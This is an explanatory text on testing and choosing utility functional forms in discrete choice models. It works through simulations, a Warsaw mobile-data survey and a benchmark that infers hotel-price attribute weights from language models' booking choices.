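Survey respondents typically answer several questions each, and the same personal characteristics affect all of a person's answers. Treating the answers as independent therefore makes the standard errors too small. If each person answers ten questions and the unexplained parts of their answers have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of an estimate can be about 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

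The standard correction for dependence among a person's choices is the clustered sandwich formula, H⁻¹VH⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the log-likelihood and V measures how much its slope, summed over each person's choices, varies between people. Resampling whole people with the bootstrap also accounts for the dependence. As Tjiong explains, the coefficients are consistent even when the dependence is ignored, if the model gives the right probability for each choice taken on its own. This condition usually fails when people have different tastes.

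### Differences between people that look like curvature

Suppose that everyone's utility is linear in x, with a weight of 0 for half of the population and 2 for the other half. A survey compares levels 3 and 5 with level 1, as surveys with a status quo option do. Averaged over the population, 3 beats 1 with probability 0.741 and 5 beats 1 with probability 0.750. Neither probability can exceed 0.75, because the indifferent half picks each option half the time. A quadratic logit fits both probabilities exactly, with a weight that falls from 0.78 at level 1 to −0.23 at level 5. An analyst would wrongly conclude that people dislike further increases in x at high levels.

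As with random answers, adding a comparison of 5 against 3 reveals the error. Under linear utility, 5 beats 3 as often as 3 beats 1, with probability 0.741, regardless of how tastes vary, but the false quadratic predicts 0.512.

That check fails if different people see different levels. Many transport surveys build their questions around each respondent's own recent trip, as Tjiong notes, so long-distance travellers see long journeys. Suppose one group compares 3 with 1 and has a constant weight of 1.2, while another group compares 5 with 3 and has a constant weight of 0.4. The pooled choices then have the same probabilities as if everyone shared the utility curve 2x − 0.2x². No test on the pooled data can separate the two explanations. The analyst needs some people who answer questions at both ends of the range.

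The second group could also have the same taste as the first but answer three times as noisily. A second attribute, such as price, helps distinguish these explanations, because extra noise would also shrink the price coefficient and a different taste for x would not.

A plain logit can represent taste differences only when recorded characteristics, such as income, account for them (*Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component* (2020) lists this among its limitations). Mixed logit gives each person their own coefficients, β, drawn from a distribution f(β). The probability of one person's series of choices is

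∫ P₁(β) × P₂(β) × … × P_T(β) f(β) dβ,

where P_t(β) is the logit probability of the person's choice in question t. The integral rarely has a formula, so software averages over random draws of β. Because the same β applies to all of a person's answers, the model also accounts for the correlation that taste differences cause between them.

A mixed logit still needs a test for curvature, because with a linear utility it gives the same probability to choosing an attribute level of 3 over 1 as to choosing 5 over 3. McFadden and Train proved in 2000 that mixed logits can approximate any random utility model, but only if the utility can include as many transformations of the attributes as the approximation requires. The analyst should therefore fit linear and curved models, each with and without mixing. If the squared term shrinks towards zero once tastes can vary, the apparent curvature came at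 least partly from differences between people.

The distribution f is also a functional form. Most applications assume a normal or similar curve, which *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice* (2018) suggests may be too rigid. Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, replaced it with a flexible distribution over a large set of points. In their data on travel choices, this model predicted new choices better than the usual mixed logits and gave significantly different willingness-to-pay estimates.

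Conversely, when the model ignored travellers' time limits in Tjiong's simulations, part of the limits' effect appeared as variation in taste. Tjiong suggests letting respondents choose neither option, so they aren't forced to accept the faster, more expensive one.

### Testing a form inside a larger one

A form is nested in another if fixing some of the larger form's coefficients produces the smaller one. For example, a straight line is a quadratic with b₂ = 0. The likelihood ratio statistic for comparing two nested forms is twice the difference between their maximised log-likelihoods. If the smaller form is true and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra coefficient. With one extra coefficient, it then exceeds 3.84 in 5 per cent of samples.

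In the running example, the quadratic fits the observed shares perfectly, so the statistic depends only on how far the linear form's probabilities are from those shares. The Kullback–Leibler divergences are 0.042 for 3 against 1, 0.044 for 5 against 3 and 0.001 for 5 against 1, and they total 0.0877 before rounding. With 100 choices per pair, the statistic is 2 × 100 × 0.0877 = 17.5, and the analyst rejects the linear form. With 20 choices per pair, it is 3.5, and the analyst would not detect the same curvature.

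Real shares vary from sample to sample. The test would detect the curvature in about 47 per cent of surveys with 20 choices per pair, and in about 99 per cent with 100. An 80 per cent chance of detection requires about 45 choices per pair. These figures assume independent answers. If dependence between answers multiplies the variance by 1.9, the test's threshold rises to about 7.3, and the analyst needs nearly twice as many choices for the same chance of detection.

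A Wald test uses only the larger model. It divides the estimate of b₂ by its standard error and squares the result, which gives 15.8 with 100 choices per pair and 3.2 with 20. The test is easy to combine with clustered standard errors, but it is unreliable near separation because the standard error grows faster than the estimate.

The Box–Cox form includes both the straight line (λ = 1) and the logarithm (λ = 0), so the analyst can test both within one model. With 100 choices per pair, the best-fitting λ is −0.41, with a 95 per cent interval from about −1.3 to 0.3. The test statistic is 17.5 for the straight line and 1.3 for the logarithm, so the analyst would reject the straight line and keep the logarithm. The logarithm is also wrong, since it never peaks, but rejecting it with 80 per cent probability would take nearly 600 choices per pair.

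A test can also miss a large departure from the assumed form if the alternative form can't represent it. Suppose an attribute has four levels with utilities 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and the survey compares neighbouring levels 100 times each. The middle step adds no utility, so a constant weight is wrong. But the pattern is symmetric, so a quadratic fits no better than a straight line, and the likelihood ratio statistic between them is zero. Testing the straight line against free level effects gives 31.7, well above the threshold of 5.99 for two extra coefficients. Analysts should therefore test each candidate form against free level effects as well as against its nearest rival.

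For mixed logit, the restriction is that a variance equals zero, the lowest value it can take. This changes the distribution of the likelihood ratio, so the 5 per cent threshold for one variance falls to 2.71. Tjiong also describes McFadden and Train's test of whether mixing is necessary, which doesn't require fitting the mixed model, and Zheng's 1996 non-parametric test of functional form. Tjiong adds that analysts seldom run formal specification tests, and that passing them doesn't prove a form true.

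### Comparing forms that are not nested

A straight line and a logarithm have one coefficient each, and neither contains the other. If they are the only candidates, the analyst can simply compare their log-likelihoods. When the number of coefficients, k, differs, an information criterion charges for the extra ones:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

L is the maximised likelihood and n is the number of choices. Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. AIC estimates how well a form will predict new choices from the same source. BIC penalises parameters more heavily, and if the true form is among the candidates, the probability that BIC picks it approaches one as n grows. When each person makes several choices, it is unclear whether n should count choices or people, so a careful analyst calculates BIC both ways.

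With 20 choices per pair, the quadratic's AIC is 1.5 lower than the straight line's, but its BIC is 0.6 higher. With 100 choices per pair, both are lower. Although the quadratic is the true form, the logarithm has a lower AIC and BIC than the quadratic at both sample sizes, because it fits nearly as well with one fewer coefficient. The quadratic would need about 150 choices per pair to have a lower AIC than the logarithm, and about 550 to have a lower BIC.

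Neither criterion shows whether a difference could be due to chance. Quang Vuong's 1989 test checks this for non-nested forms. For each choice, the analyst takes the log of the probability that each form gave to the chosen option and subtracts one log from the other. The test statistic is the average of these differences, multiplied by √n and divided by their standard deviation. It follows a standard normal distribution if both forms are equally close to the truth, even if neither is true.

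The test statistic comparing the logarithm with the straight line is 2.75 with 100 choices per pair, which favours the logarithm. With 20 per pair it is 1.23, which is too small to choose between them. The test doesn't suit nested forms, because the differences between the two forms shrink to zero when the smaller form is true. With only three levels, a quadratic can reproduce any set of utilities, so the logarithm is effectively nested in the quadratic and the likelihood ratio test is the right one to use.

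### Held-out choices and calibration

Testing predictions on choices not used in fitting gives some protection against forms that fit noise. All of a person's choices should go in either the fitting set or the test set. Otherwise the model can learn a person's quirks from some answers and score better on the others.

Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model assigned to the chosen option. It is more sensitive than the share of correct predictions because it depends on how large q is. The table gives results for the running example. Its likelihood ratios and AIC assume 100 choices per pair, and its log loss is for new choices.

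| Form | Likelihood ratio against free levels | AIC above the lowest | Log loss | Correct predictions | Weight at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17.5 | 16.2 | 0.386 | 86% | 0.74 |
| Logarithm | 1.3 | 0 | 0.359 | 86% | 0.40 |
| Quadratic (true) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.357 | 86% | 0.00 |
| Box–Cox | 0 | 0.7 | 0.357 | 86% | 0.28 |

The difference in log loss between the linear form and the true form looks tiny, and the analyst would need about 260 held-out choices for it to reach two standard errors. For the logarithm and the quadratic, the analyst would need about 3,600 choices.

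Leaving a whole type of comparison out of the fit is a harder test. If the analyst fits the forms only to comparisons of 3 against 1 and 5 against 1, the linear form predicts that 5 will be chosen over 3 with probability 0.88, and the logarithmic form predicts 0.74. The true probability is 0.69.

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time. The usual check groups choices by predicted probability, which hides the linear form's errors in this example. The linear form predicts 0.81 for both 3 over 1 and 5 over 3, and the higher level wins 80 per cent of these choices overall, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. Grouping by attribute level instead shows that the prediction is too low for 3 over 1 and too high for 5 over 3. With 100 choices per pair, these errors are 2.6 and 3.2 standard errors from zero.

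### Why a good fit may reveal little about the weights

The last three forms in the table predict almost equally well, but their weights at level 5 range from zero to 0.40. This is because the choices measure utility differences between levels, not the slope at any one level.

A different utility function can also improve the fit with little change in the estimates. In *A closer look at decision and analyst error by including nonlinearities in discrete choice models*, De Bekker-Grob, Rose and Bliemer (2013) fitted simple and complex utility functions to several healthcare surveys. The complex ones fitted significantly better, but gave quite similar estimates of willingness to pay. Even when a significant test shows that a form is wrong, the analyst still has to check whether the error affects the quantity of interest.

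A good fit is also weaker evidence for a form that could easily have fitted different data. With only three levels, the quadratic was certain to fit perfectly. The logarithm's close fit is better evidence because it could have fitted badly.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang turned this idea into a measure called restrictiveness. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, extend it from economic models to any procedure that makes predictions, including AI systems. To calculate it, they simulate many patterns of behaviour that satisfy basic economic rules, fit the model to each one without noise, and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline. A value near zero means the model can fit almost anything. In one application, they predict the sure amount that people consider as good as a gamble, using a theory in which people distort both probabilities and amounts of money.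 The three-parameter version has a restrictiveness of 0.12, and the two-parameter version has 0.58. Both predict real answers about equally well, so the success of the two-parameter version is more informative.

Their other application is closer to attribute weights. They simulated demand for 24 products and fitted plain, nested and mixed logit models to the market shares. They compared the fitted price elasticities, which depend on the slopes of the demand functions, with the true ones. All errors in the table are relative to a baseline that gives every product the same share.

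| Model | Error in market shares | Error in own-price elasticities | Error in cross-price elasticities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Nested logit | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Mixed logit | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The more flexible models fitted the shares better and the cross-price elasticities worse. But flexibility is not harmful in itself. A language model that could write and run its own code had errors of only 0.03, 0.08 and 0.11, and did better than all three logits on both shares and slopes. These results are for market shares of 24 products, so the errors may differ in size for pairwise choices. But an analyst can run a similar check on a pairwise model by simulating choices from several plausible utility functions and seeing how well each candidate model recovers the known weights.

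### Searching many forms

Analysts using standard choice models have to specify every curve and interaction in advance, as *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* points out. Six attributes with five candidate forms each give 15,625 combinations, and the option to include or leave out each of the 15 pairwise interactions raises the total to 512 million. *Fully Data-driven but Interpretable Human Behavioural Modelling with Differentiable Discrete Choice Model* (2024) argues that this makes genetic programming, which breeds and selects formulas over many rounds, too computationally demanding for finding utility functions. Researchers have also started to try language models as assistants, as in *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025).

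An automated search still depends on how the analyst sets it up. Fudenberg and colleagues asked a language model to predict how people value gambles and let it run its own code. With a neutral prompt, it chose the economists' standard family of models for 10 per cent of the simulated datasets. When the prompt asked for an economic model of risk preferences, the share rose to 58 per cent. Its accuracy on real answers barely changed across the five prompts they tried. An analyst who reads weights from a formula found this way should repeat the search with different instructions and check whether the weights change.

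Searching also produces false discoveries. Suppose utility is linear in all six attributes, and the analyst tests six squares and 15 interactions at the 5 per cent level. If the tests are independent, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one will be significant.

Another problem arises when the analyst chooses a form and then reports standard errors as if it had been fixed from the start. With 20 choices per pair, the test would fail to reject the straight line in about half of all surveys. The analyst would then report a weight of around 0.74 at every level, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.43 to 1.05. The true weight at level 5 is zero, which lies outside this interval, because the interval doesn't allow for the chance that the test missed the curvature.

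One remedy is to choose the form using half of the people and estimate the weights using the other half. The second half gives valid standard errors for the chosen form, but less data is left for choosing it. With 10 choices per pair instead of 20, the chance of detecting the curvature falls from 47 to 26 per cent. Another remedy is to bootstrap the whole procedure, including the choice of form. The resulting spread reflects uncertainty about both the form and the weights, though a bootstrap interval can still be inaccurate when the selected form changes often between samples. For a small survey, it may be better to fix a short list of forms before seeing the data and report the results for all of them.

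### Averaging over forms

Model averaging combines the estimates from all the forms instead of selecting one. A common method gives each form a share proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the form's AIC minus the lowest AIC. With 20 choices per pair, the shares are 62 per cent for the logarithm, 26 per cent for the quadratic and 12 per cent for the straight line, and the averaged weight at level 5 is 0.34.

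The analyst has to average weights at a stated level, because raw coefficients mean different things in different forms. The average also depends on which forms are included. Adding the Box–Cox form raises the averaged weight at level 1 from 1.73 to 1.93, even though Box–Cox predicts exactly the same probabilities as the quadratic. Averaging is reasonable for predicting choices, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But reporting a single weight of 0.34 leaves out the range across forms, from zero to 0.74, which a reader who has to make a decision needs to know.

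### What to report

A report on attribute weights should contain enough detail for a reader to see which results depend on the assumed form:

- every form the analyst tried, including those that failed to converge, and the rule for choosing between them
- the number of people, the number of choices for each type of comparison, any separation or penalty, and the method for handling repeated answers
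- the levels, or the population, at which the analyst calculated each weight
- the range of each weight across all the forms that the tests did not reject, with a confidence interval for each form
- the conclusions that change sign or rank when the form changes.

Economists who model decisions over time also often have to fix a parameter that their data can't determine. Lau (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, recommends showing how the results vary with that parameter and finding the breakdown point, the value at which a conclusion changes. The same method can be applied to λ in the Box–Cox form of a pairwise model. Suppose a unit of x costs 1 euro, the price coefficient is −0.4, and we want to know whether someone at level 5 would pay for another unit. With 100 choices per pair, the estimated willingness to pay is 1.85 euros at λ = 1, 1.19 at λ = 0.25, 0.99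 at λ = 0 and 0.70 at the best estimate of −0.41. The breakdown point is therefore very close to λ = 0. The interval for λ runs from −1.3 to 0.3, which includes values on both sides of that point, so we can't tell from the survey whether the person would buy the unit.

Other conclusions from the same choices are more secure. If a second attribute has a constant weight of 0.5, x has the larger weight at levels 1 and 3 under all four forms in the table. At level 5, x has the larger weight only under the straight line, which the tests reject. It is unclear whether the weight of x at level 5 is positive. The logarithm and the Box–Cox form make it positive by construction, while the quadratic estimate is zero, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.37 to 0.37.

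## How much the form has mattered in simulations and human choices

The running example has only one attribute, and its curvature is strong enough to make the errors easy to see. A researcher can test how much the form matters in a more realistic survey by simulating people with a known utility function, fitting several forms to their choices and comparing the estimates with the truth. Torres, Hanley and Riera (2010) did this for a survey about beaches in *How wrong can you be?*, with more simulated people and stronger curvature than in their 2009 version.

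### One slope for a large change and a small one

The simulation has 600 people who each answer six questions, which gives 3,600 choices. Every question offers two altered beaches at a cost and the present beach for free. The beaches differ in three environmental attributes. One of these, pollution, has levels 2, 4 and 6, and the present beach is at 6. The cost coefficient is −0.8 per euro. The true utility of pollution, x, takes one of four forms:

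- linear, −2.1x
- mildly quadratic, −2x + 0.1x²
- strongly quadratic, −5.5x + 0.5x²
- stepped, with jumps at 3 and 5 and utilities of −4.5, −9 and −13 on the three steps.

For each true form, Torres and colleagues added Gumbel errors and fitted three logit models to the choices, one linear, one quadratic and one with a separate effect for each level. They repeated this 1,000 times and calculated what people would pay to reduce pollution from 6 to 2 and from 6 to 4. The table shows the average results for the linear model, in euros.

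| True utility | True value of 6 → 2 | Linear estimate | Error | True value of 6 → 4 | Linear estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10.50 | 10.50 | 0% | 5.25 | 5.25 | 0% |
| Mildly quadratic | 6.00 | 5.85 | −2% | 2.50 | 2.93 | +17% |
| Strongly quadratic | 7.50 | 6.99 | −7% | 1.25 | 3.50 | +180% |
| Stepped | 10.63 | 10.50 | −1% | 5.00 | 5.25 | +5% |

A linear model has to assign half of the value to each half of the change. Under the strongly quadratic utility, the first half of the clean-up is worth 1.25 euros and the second half 6.25. The linear model values each at 3.50 euros, which is 2.25 too much for the first and 2.75 too little for the second, so the errors nearly cancel over the whole change. The midpoint approximation explains this, because the average midpoint here is around level 4, and any quadratic's slope at level 4 equals its average slope between levels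 2 and 6.

The 180 per cent is an extreme case. The strongly quadratic utility has its lowest point at 5.5, within the survey's range, so people would slightly prefer a beach at level 6 to one at 5.5. Few real swimmers are likely to have such preferences. The turning point also makes the true value of the smaller change very low, which inflates the percentage. Under the mild quadratic, the weight of pollution halves between levels 2 and 6, and the linear model overvalues the smaller change by 17 per cent. The mild case is probably a better guide to ordinary surveys, though the simulation does not show how strong curvature usually is.

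A simulation's conclusion can depend on which true utility function the researcher chooses. In the 2009 version of their paper, the only quadratic Torres and colleagues tested was the mild one, and they valued a change from 6 to 2. They concluded that, with simple designs and an assumed linear form, the true shape of the attribute's utility was irrelevant to its estimated value. In the 2010 version, they recommend assuming quadratic or stepped forms instead.

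Older work on recreation suggests that small changes are sometimes easier to value than large ones. Travel cost models infer the demand for a beach or lake from what visitors spend to get there. As Torres and colleagues recount, Kling found in 1989 that the functional form of such a model mattered less for small price changes than for large ones. This is probably because the loss from a small price rise is roughly the rise multiplied by the number of trips, which the researcher observes directly. The linear model in the beach simulation has no such direct observation to rely on at level 6, because it estimates one slope from the whole range. Also in 1989, Adamowicz and colleagues compared linear, logarithmic and Box–Cox demand functions and found that the form could substantially affect both the average value and its variance.

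### What a quadratic costs when utility is linear

Fitting a quadratic when the true utility is linear causes almost no bias, but it increases the variance of the estimates by an amount that depends on the change. The average estimate for either change is within 0.05 per cent of the true value.

For the change from 6 to 2, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.17 euros with the linear model and 0.18 with the quadratic. For the change from 6 to 4, it is 0.09 euros with the linear model and 0.13 with the quadratic. The linear estimate for the smaller change is half the estimate for the larger one, which is precise, while the quadratic model requires a separate estimate for the smaller change. An analyst using the quadratic model would need about 2.4 times as many people to match the linear model's precision on the smaller change.

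With 600 people, both errors are small compared with the true value of 5.25 euros, so the quadratic model guards against bias with little loss of precision. In a smaller survey the linear model can do better, because variance grows as the sample shrinks and bias does not. For the change from 6 to 4 under the stepped utility, the linear model's typical error with 600 people is 0.26 euros and the quadratic model's is 0.13. If variance is inversely proportional to sample size, the errors with 60 people would be about 0.37 and 0.43, and the linear model would do better despite its bias. Under the mild quadratic utility, where the linear model's bias is larger, the quadratic model would still do better with 60 people.

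The quadratic also does well in these simulations because pollution has only three levels. Its estimates almost exactly match those from a model with a separate effect for each level, even when the true utility is stepped. Between the levels, it can be far off. Reducing pollution from 6 to 4.5 crosses the jump at 5 and is worth 5 euros under the stepped utility, but a quadratic through the three true utilities gives 3.69. Torres and colleagues mention that using five levels led to similar results for the changes they valued.

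### When people differ in how much they mind paying

In the simulations so far, everyone has the same cost coefficient. Torres and colleagues then let it vary between people, following a lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2. Under linear utility, the average value of the change from 6 to 2 is now about 14 euros, up from 10.5, because some people hardly mind paying and so value the change highly.

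A further set of simulations added variation meant to represent differences in scale. Unlike ordinary scale differences, this variation affected only the cost coefficient, so it didn't cancel out when willingness to pay was calculated, and average willingness to pay rose to about 39 euros.

An analyst could fit a mixed logit with the correct lognormal distribution, a mixed logit with a triangular distribution, or a plain logit with one cost coefficient for everyone. The table gives the average errors when the true utility of pollution is strongly quadratic.

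| Variation in cost sensitivity | Fitted cost coefficient | 6 → 2, linear | 6 → 2, quadratic | 6 → 4, linear | 6 → 4, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | Lognormal | −9% | −1% | +174% | −1% |
| Lognormal | Constant | −11% | −6% | +167% | −39% |
| Lognormal | Triangular | −3% | +5% | +191% | −4% |
| With added scale variation | Lognormal | −7% | −5% | +179% | −5% |
| With added scale variation | Constant | −50% | −48% | +51% | −106% |

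With added scale variation, the triangular distribution gave estimates so erratic that their averages mean little.

A quadratic avoids large errors only if the model also handles cost reasonably well. With a constant cost coefficient, the quadratic undervalues the smaller change by 39 per cent in the first set of simulations. In the second set, its average estimate is slightly negative, so people would appear to need compensation for a cleaner beach. The linear model's error in that row is smaller, at 51 per cent, only because two mistakes offset each other. The constant cost coefficient roughly halves all the values, while the linear form roughly triples the value of the smaller change.

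For the larger change, the assumption about the cost coefficient affects the estimates much more than the form does. When scale variation is present and the analyst assumes a constant cost coefficient, the estimates are 48 to 50 per cent too low under all four true utilities, whichever form the analyst fits. An analyst with limited time should therefore check for differences in cost sensitivity before refining the curve for pollution, at least if the survey will be used to value large changes.

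### When the attributes interact

Torres and colleagues also simulated people whose utility is a Cobb–Douglas function of pollution and a second environmental attribute. For these people, the value of reducing pollution depends on the level of the second attribute. All three fitted models omit this dependence because they add the attributes' effects together.

When pollution has an exponent of 0.2, the true value of the change from 6 to 2 is 3.91, 3.11 or 1.78 euros, depending on whether the second attribute is at 8, 6 or 3. The linear model gives 3.41 euros at every level, with errors of −13, +10 and +91 per cent. The quadratic model gives 3.44 euros, with errors of −12, +11 and +93 per cent. Adding a squared term can't help much here because the missing term is the product of two attributes.

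For the smaller change, from 6 to 4, the quadratic reduces the errors from 11, 39 and 142 per cent to −5, 20 and 109 per cent. When pollution has an exponent of 0.8, the two models have similar errors for both changes, between −8 and +21 per cent, and the linear model is often slightly more accurate. The advice to prefer a quadratic is therefore sound for curvature in a single attribute, but an analyst who suspects that one attribute changes the weight of another needs an interaction term and a design that can identify it.

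### What surveys of real people can show

Simulations can measure each form's error because the researcher knows the true utility function. Surveys can show how much the estimates differ at the curvature real people have, but nobody knows their true utility. If two forms give different weights, the researcher can tell which form predicts the choices better, but not which weights are right.

In a study of hip and knee replacements by van der Pol and colleagues, the estimated willingness to wait for patients with different profiles varied considerably between three utility functions. The linear function gave by far the longest waits and fitted the public's choices less well than the non-linear ones. The poorer fit is evidence against using a constant weight for waiting time, but it doesn't show how long a wait people would really accept.

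Curvature can come from the way people read a survey as well as from their tastes. Economic theory predicts a nearly constant weight for money when costs are a small share of income. In *How does cost matter in health‐care discrete‐choice experiments?*, Johnson, Mohamed and colleagues (2011) tested this prediction in five surveys and found that the answers often violated it. They suggest that people use a mental shortcut, recoding the costs instead of treating them as numbers on a scale.

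Suppose people read costs of 10, 50 and 250 euros as low, medium and high, and each step up lowers utility by the same amount. The weight per euro would then appear five times as large between 10 and 50 as between 50 and 250. If the survey had used costs of 10, 130 and 250 euros, the same people's weight per euro would appear constant. A logarithm would fit the first survey much better than a straight line, but its curve would reflect the researcher's choice of costs. To detect this, the researcher could show different sets of costs to randomly chosen groups and check whether the curve differs between groups.

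Some researchers find curvature in the effect of price and keep the linear form anyway. *An information ecology approach to preferences for online medical consultation platforms*, a survey in China, tested a squared price term and a separate effect for each price, and both indicated non-linearity. It kept price linear in the main analysis because a curve would have required a reference price for every willingness-to-pay estimate and complicated the study of differences between people. It reports that its core findings held under the other forms, so detectable curvature doesn't always change a study's conclusions. Keeping price linear is reasonable for a study of which features drive willingness to pay, but a provider setting a low price would need to know willingness to pay at that price, which a single average can misstate badly.

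### Mobile data in Warsaw

A survey of mobile data packages gives a clearer idea of how large the misstatement can be. Tjiong, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing zero-price effects in stated choice surveys*, studied 302 students at the University of Warsaw in 2017. The packages differed in monthly price, data limit and the number of devices that could share the connection. Each student made 26 choices in three sets:

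1. Eight choices between the free campus Wi-Fi and two packages costing 5 to 40 złoty (a złoty was worth about 0.23 euros).
2. Eight similar choices in which the Wi-Fi cost 0, 1 or 3 złoty.
3. Ten choices between two packages, without the Wi-Fi, at prices from 0 to 40 złoty.

In the first set, a Box–Cox curve for price did not fit significantly better than a straight line (p = 0.22). In the second and third sets, which included prices of 1 to 3 złoty, the curve fitted much better, with likelihood ratio statistics of 16.5 and 89.0 against the usual threshold of 3.84. The curvature in the same students' choices was therefore detectable only when the survey included prices close to zero.

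The estimates of λ were 0.26 in the second set and 0.47 in the third, so the weight of a złoty falls as the price rises. The table shows the estimated willingness to pay, in złoty, for one more gigabyte on a package with a 5-gigabyte limit.

| Choices | Linear price | Box–Cox at 3 złoty | Box–Cox at 10 złoty | Box–Cox at 30 złoty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi or two packages (second set) | 2.11 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 2.94 |
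| Two packages (third set) | 1.64 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 2.69 |

For a package costing 3 złoty, the linear estimate is about four times the Box–Cox estimate in the second set and twice as large in the third. For a package costing 30 złoty, it is 28 per cent lower in the second set and 39 per cent lower in the third. The two estimates again agree near the middle of the price range, at about 19 złoty in the second set and 12 in the third. The average package prices in those sets were 20 and 12 złoty.

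The difference was smaller when Tjiong and colleagues valued a whole policy. They calculated how much prices could rise before they cancelled out the benefit to students of adding 10 gigabytes to both packages in the second set. The average was 5.77 złoty with a linear price and 4.12 with the Box–Cox curve. The linear value is 40 per cent higher, which would matter for a real decision but is much less than a factor of four. The gap is smaller because the calculation averages over many prices, so the errors at low and high prices partly cancel.

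The form of the price curve also affected the estimated appeal of free options. With a linear price, the coefficient for a zero price was 0.25 in the second set and 0.50 in the third, both clearly different from zero. With the Box–Cox curve, it fell to 0.08 in the second set, which was not significant, and to 0.36 in the third, which was still significant. Part of the apparent special attraction to free options was therefore a stronger dislike of each extra złoty at low prices than at high prices.

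Leaving out the zero-price term did more harm under the linear form. In questions where the Wi-Fi was free, it raised the estimated value of the extra data by 28 per cent with a linear price and by 3 per cent with the curve.

Besides fit, the study compares willingness to pay in the second and third sets, which should be the same under the correct form if students have stable preferences. The two linear estimates differ by a statistically significant 22 per cent, while none of the differences between the Box–Cox estimates is significant. Tjiong and colleagues find this reassuring, but the Box–Cox estimates in the second set are imprecise, with standard errors nearly half their size, and at 3 złoty the Box–Cox estimates differ by 48 per cent. The comparison is evidence against the linear form, but only weak evidence for the Box–Cox form.

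Differences between students could also explain some of the curvature. The models for the separate sets use the same cost coefficient for every student, but 11 per cent of students chose the Wi-Fi in every question of the first set, and 9 per cent did so in the second. If students who minded paying tended to choose the cheapest option while the others chose between expensive packages, the pooled choices would show a falling weight on price even if each student's weight were constant.

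## Attribute weights inferred from language models' choices

Differences between people can look like curvature in the utility function when an analyst pools their answers. This problem does not arise with a single language model, because researchers can ask it thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation with no memory of the others. The weights also matter in practice because developers are building assistants that book rooms and buy goods for users. When a request leaves several options open, the model's attribute weights determine what the user gets.

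### Hotel bookings under three price curves

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 language models from eight providers to book a hotel room in New York. The 179 hotels were real, with prices from $45 to $1,650 a night, and each option listed ten attributes, including star rating, review score and price. Kireyev showed each model 450 pairs of hotels four times, drawing new prices and room details each time, and repeated every question with the options in the opposite order. This gave 3,600 pairwise choices per model.

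Kireyev then fitted a logit to each language model's choices, with an intercept for any tendency to pick the first option. Kireyev tried three forms for the price term, namely a straight line, a logarithm and a separate effect for each tenth of the price distribution. Five language models picked the first option so consistently that their choices gave no usable weights, and two others hardly responded to price. Among the remaining 21, AIC favoured the straight line for ten and the logarithm for ten, with one tie.

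The straight line did best for the language models that were most sensitive to price, such as GPT-5.4. The logarithm tended to suit those that were moderately sensitive. Under a logarithm, a dollar off a $100 room has about eight times the effect of a dollar off an $800 room, but the same effect under a straight line, so a seller would need to know which form applies.

Both curves can be wrong even when one fits clearly better than the other. The free effects show that price did not affect the choices of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B up to about $200, but above that they were less likely to choose more expensive rooms. GPT-5.4 Nano was more likely to choose rooms in the second-cheapest tenth of prices than in the cheapest, perhaps because a very low price suggests poor quality. For the most price-sensitive language models, utility fell more slowly across the cheap rooms than either curve allows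 and dropped sharply only at the highest prices. Their weight on each additional dollar therefore seems to rise with price, whereas under a logarithmic curve it falls.

The choice of form also changes how different the language models appear. With the logarithmic form, the value of one extra point on the ten-point review scale for a $250 room ranges from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. The ratio of highest to lowest is 15.6 (95 per cent interval 11.7 to 23.7). With the linear form, the ratio is 31.4, well outside that interval, which allows for sampling error but not for a wrong price curve. The ranking changes much less, and no language model moves by more than three places between the two forms.

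Kireyev also reports that the ranking is identical for rooms at $100, $250 and $600. This is weak evidence of stability, because with the logarithm of price, a change in room price multiplies every language model's value by the same factor and so cannot change the ranking. GPT-5.4's value for a review point is $107 at a price of $250, which becomes $43 at $100 and $257 at $600. If another language model's utility were linear in price and its value for a review point were $150 at every price, it would rank above GPT-5.4 at $250 and below it at $600. The linear form also fits GPT-5.4's choices better, so even its $43 and $257 are doubtful.

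Some of the results don't depend on a price curve. For example, on the same questions, GPT-5.4 averaged $247 a night for the rooms it booked, compared with $393 for Phi-4 Mini.

### What random error means for a deterministic chooser

Kireyev ran the language models at temperature zero, so they always gave their highest-scoring answer. The random error in the logit therefore represents only what the formula leaves out, including any mistake in the assumed price curve. If a language model followed an exact but unusual rule, such as ignoring price below $200, its choices would look more random than those of a model whose utility changed with price in a straight line, and all its coefficients would tend to be smaller.

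In the benchmark, Kireyev found a correlation of 0.63 across 18 language models between a public index of general capability and how well the logit explained the choices, and concluded that more capable models choose more consistently. Part of that correlation could arise because the more capable models' choice rules happen to be closer to the utility function the logit assumes. But for the two models with almost no price response, the price effects estimated without an assumed curve are also flat, so a badly chosen curve doesn't explain their apparent indifference to price.

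### Reading utility differences directly

With some language models, researchers don't have to estimate utility differences from choices. Before writing each unit of text, called a token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. At a temperature of 1, the odds of writing "A" instead of "B" are the exponential of the difference between their scores. This is exactly the conditional logit, with token scores in place of systematic utility. Anyone with access to the model's weights can read the scores from a single run, so they don't have to guess the error distribution. In human surveys, that guess can produce false curvature.

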